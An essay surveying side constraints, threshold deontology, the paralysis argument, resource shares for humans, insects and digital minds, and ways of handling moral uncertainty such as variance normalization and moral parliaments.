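Most people think there are things we may not do to a person even to make the world better, such as killing one patient to give that patient's organs to three others. Philosophers call a rule against such an act a side constraint. It limits how anyone may pursue a goal, without being another goal.

The difference matters when breaking a rule once would stop someone else from breaking it more often. Suppose W is about to murder three people, and A can prevent this only by killing B, who is innocent. If A's goal were to minimize murders, A should kill B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that, on Nozick's view, A may not kill B, because the constraint forbids each of us to murder, whatever others do.

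Nozick bases constraints on the fact that people live separate lives. A person can reasonably accept some pain now to avoid worse pain later, because they also get the benefit. When one person suffers so that another can gain, no single person has both the loss and the gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this argument suggestive but incomplete. A utilitarian can reply that reducing total losses makes sense whoever bears them. And even if one person's gain can't cancel another's loss, it takes a further argument to show that imposing the loss wrongs someone.

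### Different rules for animals and people

In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considers a position he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It allows us to sacrifice an animal for other animals or for people if the total benefit exceeds the loss, but never to sacrifice a person for animals. We may sacrifice a person for other people only under far stricter conditions, if at all. On this view, animals fall somewhere between persons and stones, so they get an intermediate kind of protection.

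Nozick thinks "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" gives animals too little. It would forbid causing one person slight discomfort to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering. If people always gained more from sacrificing an animal than the animal lost, people would be utility monsters to animals, and the view would let us sacrifice animals almost without limit. He also doubts that utilitarianism is enough even for animals, since it seems to permit killing them painlessly.

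The utilitarian half of Nozick's position only rules out sacrifices that do more harm than good, and doesn't require anyone to maximise happiness. An impartial objective does require maximising total welfare, so the calculations here do that, subject to a constraint against killing people or taking what they own.

This constraint makes no difference in the many-insects case. Someone who chooses the insect option fails to help the 1,000 humans but takes nothing from them, so the insect option still wins by 1,000 to 1, or by 200 to 1 if insects are only 20% likely to matter. It would win even if the humans needed the help to survive, because the constraint forbids killing people but not letting them die.

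In the cheap-minds case, the result depends on who owns the 100 units of resources. Shulman and Bostrom note that many deontological theories, on which some acts are wrong even if they have the best results, forbid giving away other people's possessions and treat giving away your own as admirable but optional. Humans can therefore keep whatever they already own. If nobody owns the resources, or they come from a public fund, the digital minds can still get everything. Most future resources could be unowned, since Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, expect the overwhelming majority to lie in outer space, where current property arrangements offer no stable framework.

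The constraint does matter if helping the insects requires harming someone. If the insect option involved killing one person, the constraint would forbid it, and the mixed option would have the highest total of the remaining options.

### Letting large stakes break the constraint

An absolute constraint would forbid killing one person even to save billions. Many deontologists therefore hold that stakes above some threshold justify breaking the constraint, a view called threshold deontology.

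Suppose the threshold is 100,000 units of welfare for each person killed. The insect option produces 1,000,000 units, so the constraint permits the killing. It does so even if the mixed option is available without killing anyone, since the insect option produces 199,100 more units than the mixed one. In the doubtful-insects case, the insect option's expected lead over the mixed option is only 39,100 units, so the constraint forbids the killing. If the human option were the only alternative, the expected lead would be 199,000 units and the constraint would permit it.

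Raising the threshold only increases the number of insects needed to override the constraint. At 100,000 units per victim, giving a millionth of a unit to each of the 5 × 10^16 ground-living ants could justify killing up to 500,000 people. A designer could count only fairly large individual benefits towards the threshold, but that would be limited aggregation and would bring the same problems.

The threshold applies per victim because, if it applied per project, someone could merge two programmes that each killed one person and produced 60,000 units, and the combined 120,000 units would pass.

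The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects that thresholds are ad hoc. According to Moore's (2018) summary of the complaint in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, they are added in desperation to escape counterexamples and have nothing to do with the ideas behind the theory. The difficulty is also practical, because someone's life may depend on whether the threshold is 100,000 or 2,000,000, and the fact that people live separate lives gives no reason to choose either number.

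### If insects hold constraints

Insects, like people, live separate lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that most animals do, and raises the question of whether they also have rights. If insects have rights, then driving a car, ploughing a field and building a house all involve killing beings we may not kill.

Giving insects much weaker constraints doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the threshold for killing an insect is a millionth of the human one, or 0.1 units. If the thresholds add up, the human option, which produces 1,000 units, becomes impermissible if it kills more than 10,000 insects. Clearing land for a clinic might kill that many, and insects would then dominate the decision even though nobody was proposing to help them.

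If we are unsure whether constraints protect insects, we face a similar question about where to draw the line. One common proposal is that an act is permissible if the probability that it breaches a constraint is low enough. Tarsney notes in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that any particular cutoff seems arbitrary. If someone is 20% confident that killing insects breaches a constraint, a cutoff of 10% forbids ploughing and a cutoff of 30% allows it, regardless of how many insects die or how many people need the food.

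### The paralysis argument

Constraints may make ordinary life impermissible even if they protect only humans. *The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) starts from the fact that small acts change who will exist. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A few milliseconds can decide which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. The resulting person will affect many others, who will affect the next generation. Over time, some people will die in car accidents because of your trip, and others will avoid accidents that would have killed them.

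You have no reason to expect the trip to cause more deaths than it prevents. But people who accept constraints usually think that the reason not to kill someone is stronger than the reason to save someone, so the deaths and rescues don't cancel out. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to accepting a dollar to roll a pair of enchanted dice that will kill someone if the result is average or higher and save someone if it is lower. Rolling the dice seems wrong. If the trip is relevantly similar, you should stay at home and do as little as possible.

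They regard this conclusion as absurd and present it as a reason to doubt the assumptions behind it. The conclusion does have a precedent in Jain ethics. The most devout Jains take extraordinary care not to harm any living thing, and the ideal death is to sit motionless until one starves.

MacAskill and Mogensen answer several replies:

- **Unforeseeable effects don't count.** It is hard to say how unlikely an effect must be before we may ignore it. If we ignored every outcome below some fixed probability, we would treat a small risk of killing a million people like an equally small risk of killing one.
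- **Other people's choices come in between.** An arms dealer who sells weapons to a murderous dictator still does harm in the relevant sense, although the dictator chooses to use them.
- **Nobody's prospects get worse.** Each future person is as likely to gain from your trip as to lose. But suppose a community could buy an ambulance that would automatically run over a pedestrian whenever this was necessary to save more people on board. It might improve everyone's chances of survival, and they think it would still be wrong to use it.

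The ambulance example is a weaker answer than the other two. The ambulance's owners know how it will kill people and could choose an ambulance that doesn't, whereas nobody can say whether a trip to the shops makes any particular death more likely. An institution that judges policies by the risks they impose on each person could reasonably treat the two cases differently.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and Altruistic Longtermism*, questions how strong the preference for avoiding harm has to be. Having a child sets off endless harms and benefits, yet few deontologists think it is wrong. If they are right, avoiding harm can't matter so much more than providing benefits that we should refrain from acts that cause both. The post adds that the benefits in a typical life may far exceed the harms.

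MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution to the paralysis argument is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, since the expected benefits might then outweigh the unforeseeable harms. They acknowledge that this is extremely demanding. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and Altruistic Longtermism* argues that the solution fails, because making a long future more likely also leads to vastly more harm, which the original reasoning would forbid.

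These replies help less if side constraints protect insects. A farmer can foresee that ploughing will kill insects, and no one else's choice intervenes between the ploughing and the deaths. Nor can we assume that the average insect's life contains more good than harm. To allow farming, a designer would have to make the constraints protecting insects very weak or drop them, and count insects' welfare in some other way.

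### If only humans hold constraints

Restricting constraints to humans requires a reason that more capable minds would not also meet. Nozick's candidates, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, include self-consciousness, rationality, free will, moral agency and the ability to guide one's life by an overall conception of it. A sufficiently advanced digital mind could have all of these. (Nozick also mentions having a soul, which would be hard to test for.)

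If the same constraints apply to digital minds and humans, neither may kill or delete the other to free up resources. This protects both, but it gives humans no claim to resources that nobody owns.

Digital minds might also have a higher moral status than humans, which would make them what Shulman and Bostrom call super-patients. Some philosophers deny that anything could exceed the full moral status of a human. Others, including Kagan, think that the capacities that give humans their status could exist to a superhuman degree. In that case, super-patients could adapt Nozick's formula, applying utilitarianism to humans and Kantianism to themselves.

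Shulman and Bostrom recommend checking any special treatment of humans against two principles. The first is that beings with the same functions and conscious experience should have the same moral status whether they are made of neurons or silicon. The second is that such beings should have the same status whether they were born or built. A constraint that protected a person but not an exact digital emulation of that person's brain would violate both.

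### Reserving a share

To protect humans from neglect as well as harm, a designer can reserve a share of resources for them. Every party gets a guaranteed minimum, and the designer allocates the rest according to the objective. The designer chooses the reserved share directly. Under Hong's rule, the share follows from a concave function, and in a moral parliament it results from bargaining.

In the cheap-minds case, if humans get a fraction s of the resources and digital minds are k times as efficient, the cost is easy to calculate:

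fraction of total welfare lost = s × (1 − 1/k)

| Reserved for humans | Human welfare | Digital welfare | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | none |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 99,990 | 99,990.01 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1 | 99,000 | 99,001 | 1% |
| 10% | 10 | 90,000 | 90,010 | 10% |

Reserving a share of resources for humans cannot reduce total welfare by more than that share, however efficient digital minds are. If they were only 1% more efficient than humans, reserving 10% would reduce the total by about 0.1%.

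Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They estimate that the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second for a total utilitarian, which matches the table, and suggest that it may be at least 90% as good as the first from an ordinary human perspective. Each side could expect only about half of what it wants from a coin toss between the two extreme policies, so both should prefer the compromise.

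The 90% figure depends on how rich the future is. In the cheap-minds case, 0.01% of the resources is a hundredth of a unit, which can't sustain anyone if each human needs a whole unit. Shulman and Bostrom assume that digital minds will create astronomical wealth. Suppose total resources are a million times what humanity needs to subsist, and human welfare rises with the logarithm of resources, starting from zero at subsistence. Humans would then get only a third as much welfare from 0.01% of the resources as from all of them. To reach 90%, the total would have to be 10^40 times subsistence. But if more wealth stopped improving human lives at 1,000 times subsistence, humans would lose nothing with a total of ten million times subsistence.

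Suppose each group in the many-insects case must get at least half of the most it could get. Only the mixed option qualifies, because it gives humans 90% of their maximum and insects 80% of theirs. It produces about 20% less total welfare than the option with the highest total, with or without the doubt about insects. The number of insects elsewhere and whether their lives are good or bad make no difference. But if the minimum were 85% for both groups, no option would qualify. The guarantee to insects would also deprive 100 humans of their benefit even if insects felt nothing.

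### Setting the share

A reserved share needs a justification beyond the assumption that humans matter more. Shulman and Bostrom defend theirs as a practical compromise that may not be ideal in theory but hedges against moral error and reduces conflict. They compare it with the common view that we may protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

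Shulman and Bostrom are more cautious about other grounds for human privilege. If humans deserve a large share because they hold power over digital minds, they would no longer deserve it once they lost that power. If we may favour members of our own communities, digital minds who work as advisers or assistants may belong to those communities more than human strangers on the other side of the world do. Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether favouring humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, since people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans.

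Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose three minimum levels, and think the case for each is weaker than for the one before. The first is that everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life. The second is that everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. The third is that the existing human population should control a significant fraction of all resources, such as 10%. A quadrillionth each for eight billion people comes to 0.0008% of the total, while dividing 10% equally among them would give each person 12,500 times as much.

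A designer also has to decide whether to guarantee a share or an amount. If humans own 10 of 100 units and the economy then doubles ten times, those 10 units become about 0.01% of the total. The humans are no poorer, but they have far less influence over the institutions that protect their property.

### Keeping the share when one party can multiply

A guaranteed equal payment to every individual, like a universal basic income, would fall below what humans need once digital minds multiply. Shulman and Bostrom point out that paying according to benefit would be no better for humans, since the same money might buy a year of life for a digital mind or a day for a human.

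A fixed share for humanity as a whole avoids this, but someone has to decide who counts as human. Bostrom and Shulman think a person could survive as a digital emulation of their own brain. Suppose ten humans live on a reserve of 10 units, and one of them becomes an emulation and copies itself until there are 91 emulations. If all 91 count as human and everyone gets an equal part, the nine biological humans get a tenth of a unit each and starve. Excluding the copies would violate the principle that status shouldn't depend on material or origin, unless the rule limited the claims anyone could create by copying themselves.

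Shulman and Bostrom favour limits of this kind. Instead of requiring the bond from creators, a society could issue a fixed number of reproductive permits. Such a rule would violate reproductive liberty if applied to humans today, but it need not discriminate against digital minds if we would accept it for humans who could reproduce as fast. Limits would also protect digital minds, because competition among rapidly growing numbers of workers could push wages down to the cost of running a machine.

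Voting raises the same problem. If every digital mind had a vote, they could soon form an enormous majority and rewrite the rules on property and public spending. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, we must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate their production.

One solution is to make anyone who copies themselves share their vote with the copies. A mind that made 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy, so copying would bring no political advantage. This works for self-copying but not for a company that builds new minds, since the company has no vote to share. Those minds would have to get either full votes, which would reward mass production, or none.

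Even a fair division may not last. If digital minds ran 1,000 times as fast as humans, 80,000 years of their history would pass in one human lifetime. Bostrom and Shulman note that if wars and expropriations were as frequent per year of digital history as they have been in human history, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them.

One suggestion is that AI systems called treaty bots could enforce agreements permanently. Two parties who distrust each other might build one together, but the more capable party could hide a flaw that the other would miss. It would be safer for the less capable party to design the bot and the more capable one to inspect it, if the less capable party can build one.

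Shulman and Bostrom also propose creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. We might object to engineering a child's loyalties this way. They reply that a digital mind has no natural default, so its programmers have to choose some preferences for it, and that it might hold them without inner conflict. But Bostrom and Shulman also warn that engineered consent doesn't reliably protect an AI. The minds' support might therefore keep the arrangement stable without showing that it was fair to them.

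Bostrom and Shulman also advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially choices that could remove the will to reverse them. A digital majority may abolish the human share if later generations can revise it, but if they can't, a share that turns out to be far too large or too small will stay that way.

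## Giving each moral theory an equal spread of stakes

A reserved share protects each group whichever moral theory is right. A designer could instead limit the extra influence a theory gets when it assigns enormous stakes to a choice. In the doubtful-insects case, the theory that counts insects decides the outcome despite having only 20% credence. This is because its scores run from 1,000 to 1,000,000, while those of the theory that counts only humans run from 0 to 1,000. Statistical normalization rescales every theory's scores to the same spread before weighting them by credence.

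### Why stakes are hard to compare

Expected choiceworthiness adds up scores from different theories, so it needs a way to convert between their units. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) compares this to converting currencies. A theory can imply that the gap between two options is twice the gap between two others. But multiplying all its scores by ten wouldn't change which options come out best, so the theory alone doesn't fix the size of its unit.

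An example in *Moral Uncertainty* shows how hard it is to find an exchange rate between even two similar theories. Suppose a drug would give someone nine more years of life. Under utilitarianism, this has a value of 9, whatever the person's age. Under a prioritarian theory that takes the square root of years lived, its value is √25 − √16 = 1 for a 16-year-old and √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 for a 64-year-old. One prioritarian unit is therefore worth 9 utilitarian units if we treat the two values as equal for the younger person, but about 17 if we treat them as equal for the older person.

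The rate can determine the whole decision. The book discusses a case from the philosopher Brian Hedden in which a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If a unit of average welfare is worth the same as a unit of total welfare, we should adopt the policy unless we are more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. If we instead set the rate so that the average and total views agree about the stakes in a world of 10^100 people, the average view determines almost every real decision.

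### Ways of equalizing the spread

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving all moral theories the same range by treating each theory's best available option as equally good and each theory's worst as equally bad.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, object that the range depends only on the two most extreme options. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. If the two theories have the same range across all possible choices, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. She must therefore tell the truth, and would have to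 even if her credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%.

Two other measures of spread take every option into account. The mean absolute difference is the average gap between two options. The variance is the average squared distance of the options from the theory's mean score, and its square root is the standard deviation. To give all theories the same variance, we calculate

normalized score = (choiceworthiness − the theory's mean) ÷ the theory's standard deviation

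We then multiply each normalized score by the credence in the theory and add up the results.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two arguments that variance is the best way to give theories "equal say", meaning that theories with equal credence have equal influence.

One argument for equalizing variance is geometrical. A theory that gives every option the same score never affects a decision, so we can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. The human-only theory scores the three options in the doubtful-insects case at 1,000, 900 and 0, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. The nearest indifferent theory gives each option the mean, about 633. The straight-line distance between the two points is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances. If we instead measure distance by the largest gap between coordinates,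 the same argument supports equalizing the range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the straight line because it treats all directions alike, but they admit that this isn't decisive.

Their other argument comes from the theory of voting. Suppose we know nothing about how our credence will be divided, and we add a tiny amount to one theory. The chance that this reverses the ranking of two options is proportional to the gap between them on that theory. If equal say means an equal chance of changing the decision, we should therefore equalize the mean absolute difference. If equal say also depends on how much each change matters, we should multiply the chance of a reversal by the size of the improvement. This gives the gap squared, and equalizing the average squared gap is the same as equalizing the variance. They tentatively conclude that variance is the best measure because it is the only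 one that both arguments can support.

### The test cases

The table shows the variance-normalized scores in the doubtful-insects case.

| Option | Only humans count | Insects count too | Combined at 80% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human option | 0.82 | −1.39 | 0.37 |
| Mixed option | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Insect option | −1.41 | 0.93 | −0.94 |

The mixed option wins because both theories rank it well above their worst option. It ranks first when the credence that insects matter is between about 11% and 81%. The human option wins at lower credences, and the insect option wins at higher ones. With a plain expected sum, the mixed option won only in a narrow band below 0.45%.

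The choice of statistic for measuring spread hardly matters here. Equalizing the range puts the mixed option first between about 11% and 82%. With three equally weighted options, the mean absolute difference always gives the same result as the range, because the three gaps between pairs of options add up to twice the range.

The number of insects also doesn't matter much. If the programme helped a million times as many insects, the normalized scores would change only in the third decimal place. This keeps large numbers from dominating, but it also makes the objective insensitive to cases where far more is at stake for insects. In the variation where the humans gain only small conveniences and the insects escape suffering, the insects' total gain is a hundred million times the humans', but the normalized scores are almost the same as before.

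With only two options, the method ignores the stakes. If the mixed option is unavailable, each theory's preferred option scores 1 under that theory and the other scores −1. With 80% credence in the theory that favors the human option and 20% in the one that favors the insect option, the human option scores 0.6 and the insect option −0.6. The option favored by the theory with more credence always wins, even when the choice is between 1,000 small conveniences for humans and relief from suffering for a trillion insects.

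The cheap-minds case has many options, but the result is still all or nothing. Suppose the decision-maker is unsure whether digital minds matter. Moving a unit of resources from humans to digital minds loses 1 unit of welfare on the theory that they don't matter and gains 999 on the theory that they do. After normalization, the loss and the gain are the same size. Humans therefore get all 100 units of resources if her credence that digital minds matter is 49%, and nothing if it is 51%.

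If she is certain that insects or digital minds matter and accepts the plain sum, normalization changes nothing, because it equalizes the stakes across theories, not across moral patients. Dividing her credence among several theories doesn't help if they all give the same ranking. For example, if one theory equates welfare with pleasure and another with the satisfaction of preferences, but both add up insect welfare and rank the insect option first, that option still comes first however we rescale them.

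### When the high stakes are real

In the doubtful-insects case, normalization makes a benefit to a human worth far less on the theory that counts insects than on the theory that doesn't. That theory's standard deviation is about 960 times the other's, so after rescaling, the same human benefit is worth about 1/960 as much on it. Yet the two theories agree completely about humans and differ only about insects, so it would be natural to give the benefit the same value on both. Normalization works as if anyone who came to believe that insects matter also had to conclude that humans matter far less than she had thought.

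*Moral Uncertainty* uses this kind of example to argue that normalization doesn't show how theories actually compare. It also imagines a man called Meursault who stops believing in the value of art, then of other people's welfare, and finally of his own happiness. He would say that he sees less and less value in the world. But if normalization were right about how theories compare, each loss would make whatever he still valued more important, until the last step, when all value would disappear at once.

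The book therefore recommends equalizing variance only for theories that we can't otherwise compare. By that standard, the designer shouldn't normalize in the doubtful-insects case, and the insect option wins. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues allow that we might know how two theories compare and still choose to normalize them, so that theories with extreme stakes don't have too much influence. A designer who uses normalization to protect humans has to defend it on that basis, as a deliberate departure from the apparent stakes.

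Normalization also makes the result depend on whether the 20% is the chance that insects are sentient or the credence that sentient insects matter morally. In the first case, there may be only one moral theory, on which all sentient beings count. If so, normalizing it can't change the order of its expected scores, and the insect option wins. In the second case, the mixed option wins. Yet the decision-maker may not know which kind of doubt they have, like Sophie with her chicken in *Moral Uncertainty*.

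### One decision or all of them

The calculations above normalize within a single decision, which philosophers call the narrow approach. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow method can produce a cycle. In their example, someone divides her credence among three theories that score options A, B and C as follows.

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 40% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
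| S | 30% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 30% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, she chooses the one favored by the theories with more combined credence. She therefore chooses B over A (favored by theories with 70% of her credence), C over B (70%), and A over C (60%).

The broad approach avoids these cycles by calculating each theory's average variance across all the decisions that someone might face. Some decisions can then matter more than others under a given theory. But the designer must assign a probability to each possible decision before she knows which ones will arise, and this prior can determine the result.

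Suppose every decision offers three options with human benefits of 1,000, 900 and 0, and some decisions also affect insects, exactly as in the doubtful-insects case. If more than about one decision in 300 affects insects, the mixed option still ranks first in those decisions. If fewer do, the insect option ranks first, because the rare decisions about insects barely increase the theory's average variance, so the rescaling barely reduces its stakes. It would be very difficult to justify a prior precise enough to determine whether the share of decisions affecting insects is above or below that threshold.

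Cotton-Barratt and colleagues still prefer the broad approach, because they want to say what makes a choice correct, not to provide an easy method. MacAskill and Ord, writing with Bykvist in *Moral Uncertainty* the same year, tentatively prefer the narrow approach, partly because people can apply it. They doubt that anyone could exploit its cycles, but Gustafsson disagrees. Neither approach is satisfactory, because an objective has to be usable and should rank options consistently.

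The narrow approach's result also depends on which options are available. With only the human and mixed options, the human option wins at 80% and 20%. Adding the insect option makes the mixed option win, even though the insect option itself comes last.

Someone could use this to manipulate the result. Suppose we add a fourth option that does nothing for humans and reduces insect welfare by 100 million units. It isn't the best option under either theory, but it increases the spread of the theory that counts insects so much that, after rescaling, that theory's differences among the other three options almost vanish. The human option then ranks first unless the credence that insects matter is above about 92%. A designer could remove options that are worse than another on every theory, but an opponent could get around this by giving the harmful option a small benefit for humans that makes it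 the best option for them.

Listing the same option twice can also change the variance. *Moral Uncertainty* responds by giving each option a weight and dividing that weight when one option splits into two. Gustafsson points out that this doesn't help when someone adds a genuinely new option with the same value as an existing one.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these methods with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, is less impressed by variance. In the blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he shows that variance can also change when we distinguish between situations that every theory considers equivalent, such as two that differ only in the colour of ink on a proposal. The range is unaffected by such distinctions or by duplicate options. Armstrong finds that it has the best formal properties of the methods he compares, although he calls it the "dumbest". Under all of these methods,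 an option that nobody chooses can still change the result.

### A plan that every theory ranks lower

Gustafsson's more serious objection concerns choices made over time. Suppose a foundation divides its credence equally between two theories. It expects a new argument to raise its credence in one of them to 60%, but doesn't know which. Once it finds out, it will choose between a specialised project and a balanced one. The specialised project scores 5 on the theory that the argument favours and 1 on the other, while the balanced project scores 4 on both. Each theory uses its own units, so the example doesn't assume that we can compare scores between theories.

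With two options, variance normalization follows the theory with more credence, so the foundation will choose the specialised project whichever way the argument goes. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it. The expected score of this plan on that theory is therefore

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

The calculation for the other theory is the same. If the foundation always chose the balanced project, it would score 4 on both theories. It knows in advance that normalization will lead it to a plan that is worse by every theory it takes seriously.

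Gustafsson also gives a longer version of the example in which a separate random event determines the stakes, and the problem remains. The shorter version might seem contrived because its stakes depend on which theory the argument supports.

The foundation could avoid the problem by normalizing complete plans before the argument arrives and then sticking to the best one. Gustafsson objects that the foundation would then have to ignore new moral evidence, and that nothing makes the earlier time special. An institution might have less trouble with this than a person, since it can commit to a policy for good reasons. It would still have to decide on a starting date for its planning, and a different date could lead to a different choice.

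Gustafsson also rejects normalizing across all possible options. On the total view, options can be arbitrarily good or bad, so the variance of their values may be undefined. A prior that makes extreme options unlikely enough can solve this, but he finds it implausible that what we should do now depends on which options we thought likely before we had any evidence.

He concludes that expected choiceworthiness may be the best approach, even if the exchange rate is arbitrary. It avoids the foundation's mistake as long as the rate stays the same. Discovering a universal scale wouldn't alone remove the arbitrariness, because two versions of utilitarianism could rank everything identically but assign different stakes. None of the usual arguments for utilitarianism gives a reason to believe one version rather than the other.

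A designer could therefore choose a rate once and keep it. In the doubtful-insects case, dividing all the scores of the theory that counts insects by any number between about 55 and 2,000 puts the mixed option first. A fixed divisor in that range avoids cycles and the foundation's mistake, but it doesn't limit the influence of numbers, since helping 1,000 times as many insects would cancel out a divisor of 1,000.

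### Experiments with learning agents

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) tests variance normalization in simple grid worlds, where software agents that learn by trial and error face trolley problems. In the basic version, the agent can let a trolley hit X people or redirect it towards one person. These outcomes score −X and −1 under the utilitarian theory, and 0 and −1 under the deontological theory, which counts only harm that the agent causes.

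Ecoffet and Lehman compared variance normalization with Nash voting, in which a separate learner represents each theory and has a limited budget of votes. In the basic trolley problem, Nash voting always followed the theory with more credence, however many people were on the track, because each learner used its whole budget. It became somewhat sensitive to the stakes when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and the learners had reason to save votes. Variance normalization responded to the number of people even in the basic problem. It could do so with only two options because they averaged each theory's variance over the situations the agent might encounter, as the broad approach does.

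Another version added a compromise.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Redirect the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Variance normalization led to redirecting the trolley when the two theories had similar credence. Nash voting almost never did, although it sometimes led to a compromise if the learners had trained without knowing which opponent they would face.

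In the last experiment, the agent could also take a "doomsday" action, which scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never chose it, but under variance normalization, adding it changed many decisions from redirecting the trolley to doing nothing. As in the example with an option that harms insects, the terrible outcome increased one theory's spread more than the other's. Nash voting gave the same results with and without the doomsday action. Ecoffet and Lehman didn't recommend either method, and suggested that the right one may depend on the theories and the setting.

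In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) imagine a firefighting robot with 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a deontological theory whose scores are about a thousand times larger. If the robot maximises expected choiceworthiness, the deontological theory determines its choices. They argue that we can't simply normalize such differences away, because some obligations do have extreme stakes. For example, international law prohibits torture whatever the consequences.

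Their alternatives are to rank options by the credence-weighted median score or by a trimmed average, which leaves out the most extreme scores. They prove that the median never lets a theory with low credence dominate. With only two theories, however, the median follows the one with more credence, so in the doubtful-insects case it ranks the human option first, ahead of the compromise. The trimmed average gives the same result if it discards the top and bottom fifth of credence, but if it discards only the top and bottom tenth, the insect option wins.

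*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) avoids exchange rates by ranking moral theories by priority, with ties allowed, and comparing arguments based on them about possible plans. The designer must still decide the order. If a theory that counts only humans had strict priority, insects could affect a decision only when two options were equally good for humans.

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, instead adjust the credences to the situation. A robot in a burning hospital, for example, might give utilitarianism less weight when it can't reliably predict how many people a stock of insulin will save. Because the adjustment can differ between actions, an option that every theory prefers can lose. Suppose one theory scores A at 10 and B at 9, while another scores A at 2 and B at 1. If the theories have equal weight for B, B scores 5. If the first theory has only a tenth of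 the weight for A, A scores 2.8. Szabo and Modgil defend this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when we combine the groups. The same reversal could occur if a designer adjusted credences because effects on insects are hard to predict.

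## Moral parliaments and bargaining between theories

Normalization rescales each theory's scores and adds them up. In a moral parliament, the decision-maker instead imagines delegates for every moral theory she finds plausible, lets them negotiate, and does what they decide.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched the moral parliament in a 2009 blog post, *Moral Uncertainty – Towards a Solution?*, based on work with Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability. In Bostrom's example, someone gives 90% credence to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates would concede most issues to win the few they care about most, so this person might donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom called the model a metaphor and didn't think it was exactly right.

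Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, specified the procedure in more detail. Delegates can trade votes across motions, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. They then use proportional chances voting, in which an option with 20% of the votes has a 20% chance of winning. Under majority rule, 51 delegates out of 100 could ignore the other 49. With proportional chances, even ten delegates have a 10% chance of imposing something the rest hate, so the others have a reason to bargain with them.

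A real lottery would sometimes select an option that almost nobody supported, so in both Bostrom's sketch and Newberry and Ord's version, the decision-maker takes whichever option got the most votes. The delegates bargain and vote in the mistaken belief that a lottery will decide.

Newberry and Ord's main example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that clams also count, and 20% in a theory that forbids pork. The pie is best under her most likely theory, while the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. The outcome is uncertain because the example doesn't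 specify how strongly each theory favours each meal, and nobody has fully specified how the delegates negotiate.

A moral parliament gives each theory delegates in proportion to its credence, however high the stakes are according to that theory. Newberry and Ord mention a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. This theory could dominate an expected-value calculation even at very low credence, but in a parliament it would have only a few delegates.

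### A deal over insects

In the doubtful-insects case, the theory that only humans count has 80 seats and the theory that insects also count has 20. Without a deal, each theory's delegates vote for the option they prefer.

| Outcome | Score if only humans count | Score if insects count too |
|---|---|---|
| No deal: 80% chance of the human option, 20% of the insect option | 800 | 200,800 |
| Mixed option | 900 | 800,900 |

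Both sets of delegates prefer the mixed option to the lottery, so they agree to vote for it. They would do the same if a million times as many insects could be helped, because the delegates who count insects would still prefer 80% of the benefit for certain to a 20% chance of all of it.

The mixed option is better than the lottery for both sides whenever the credence that insects matter is between 10% and about 80%. A plain expected sum selects it only when that credence is between 0.0125% and 0.45%. Newberry and Ord argue that this contrast holds generally. Expected choiceworthiness trades one theory's scores against another's at a fixed rate, so it tends to select an option that is best on one theory, while bargaining tends to select options that are fairly good on both.

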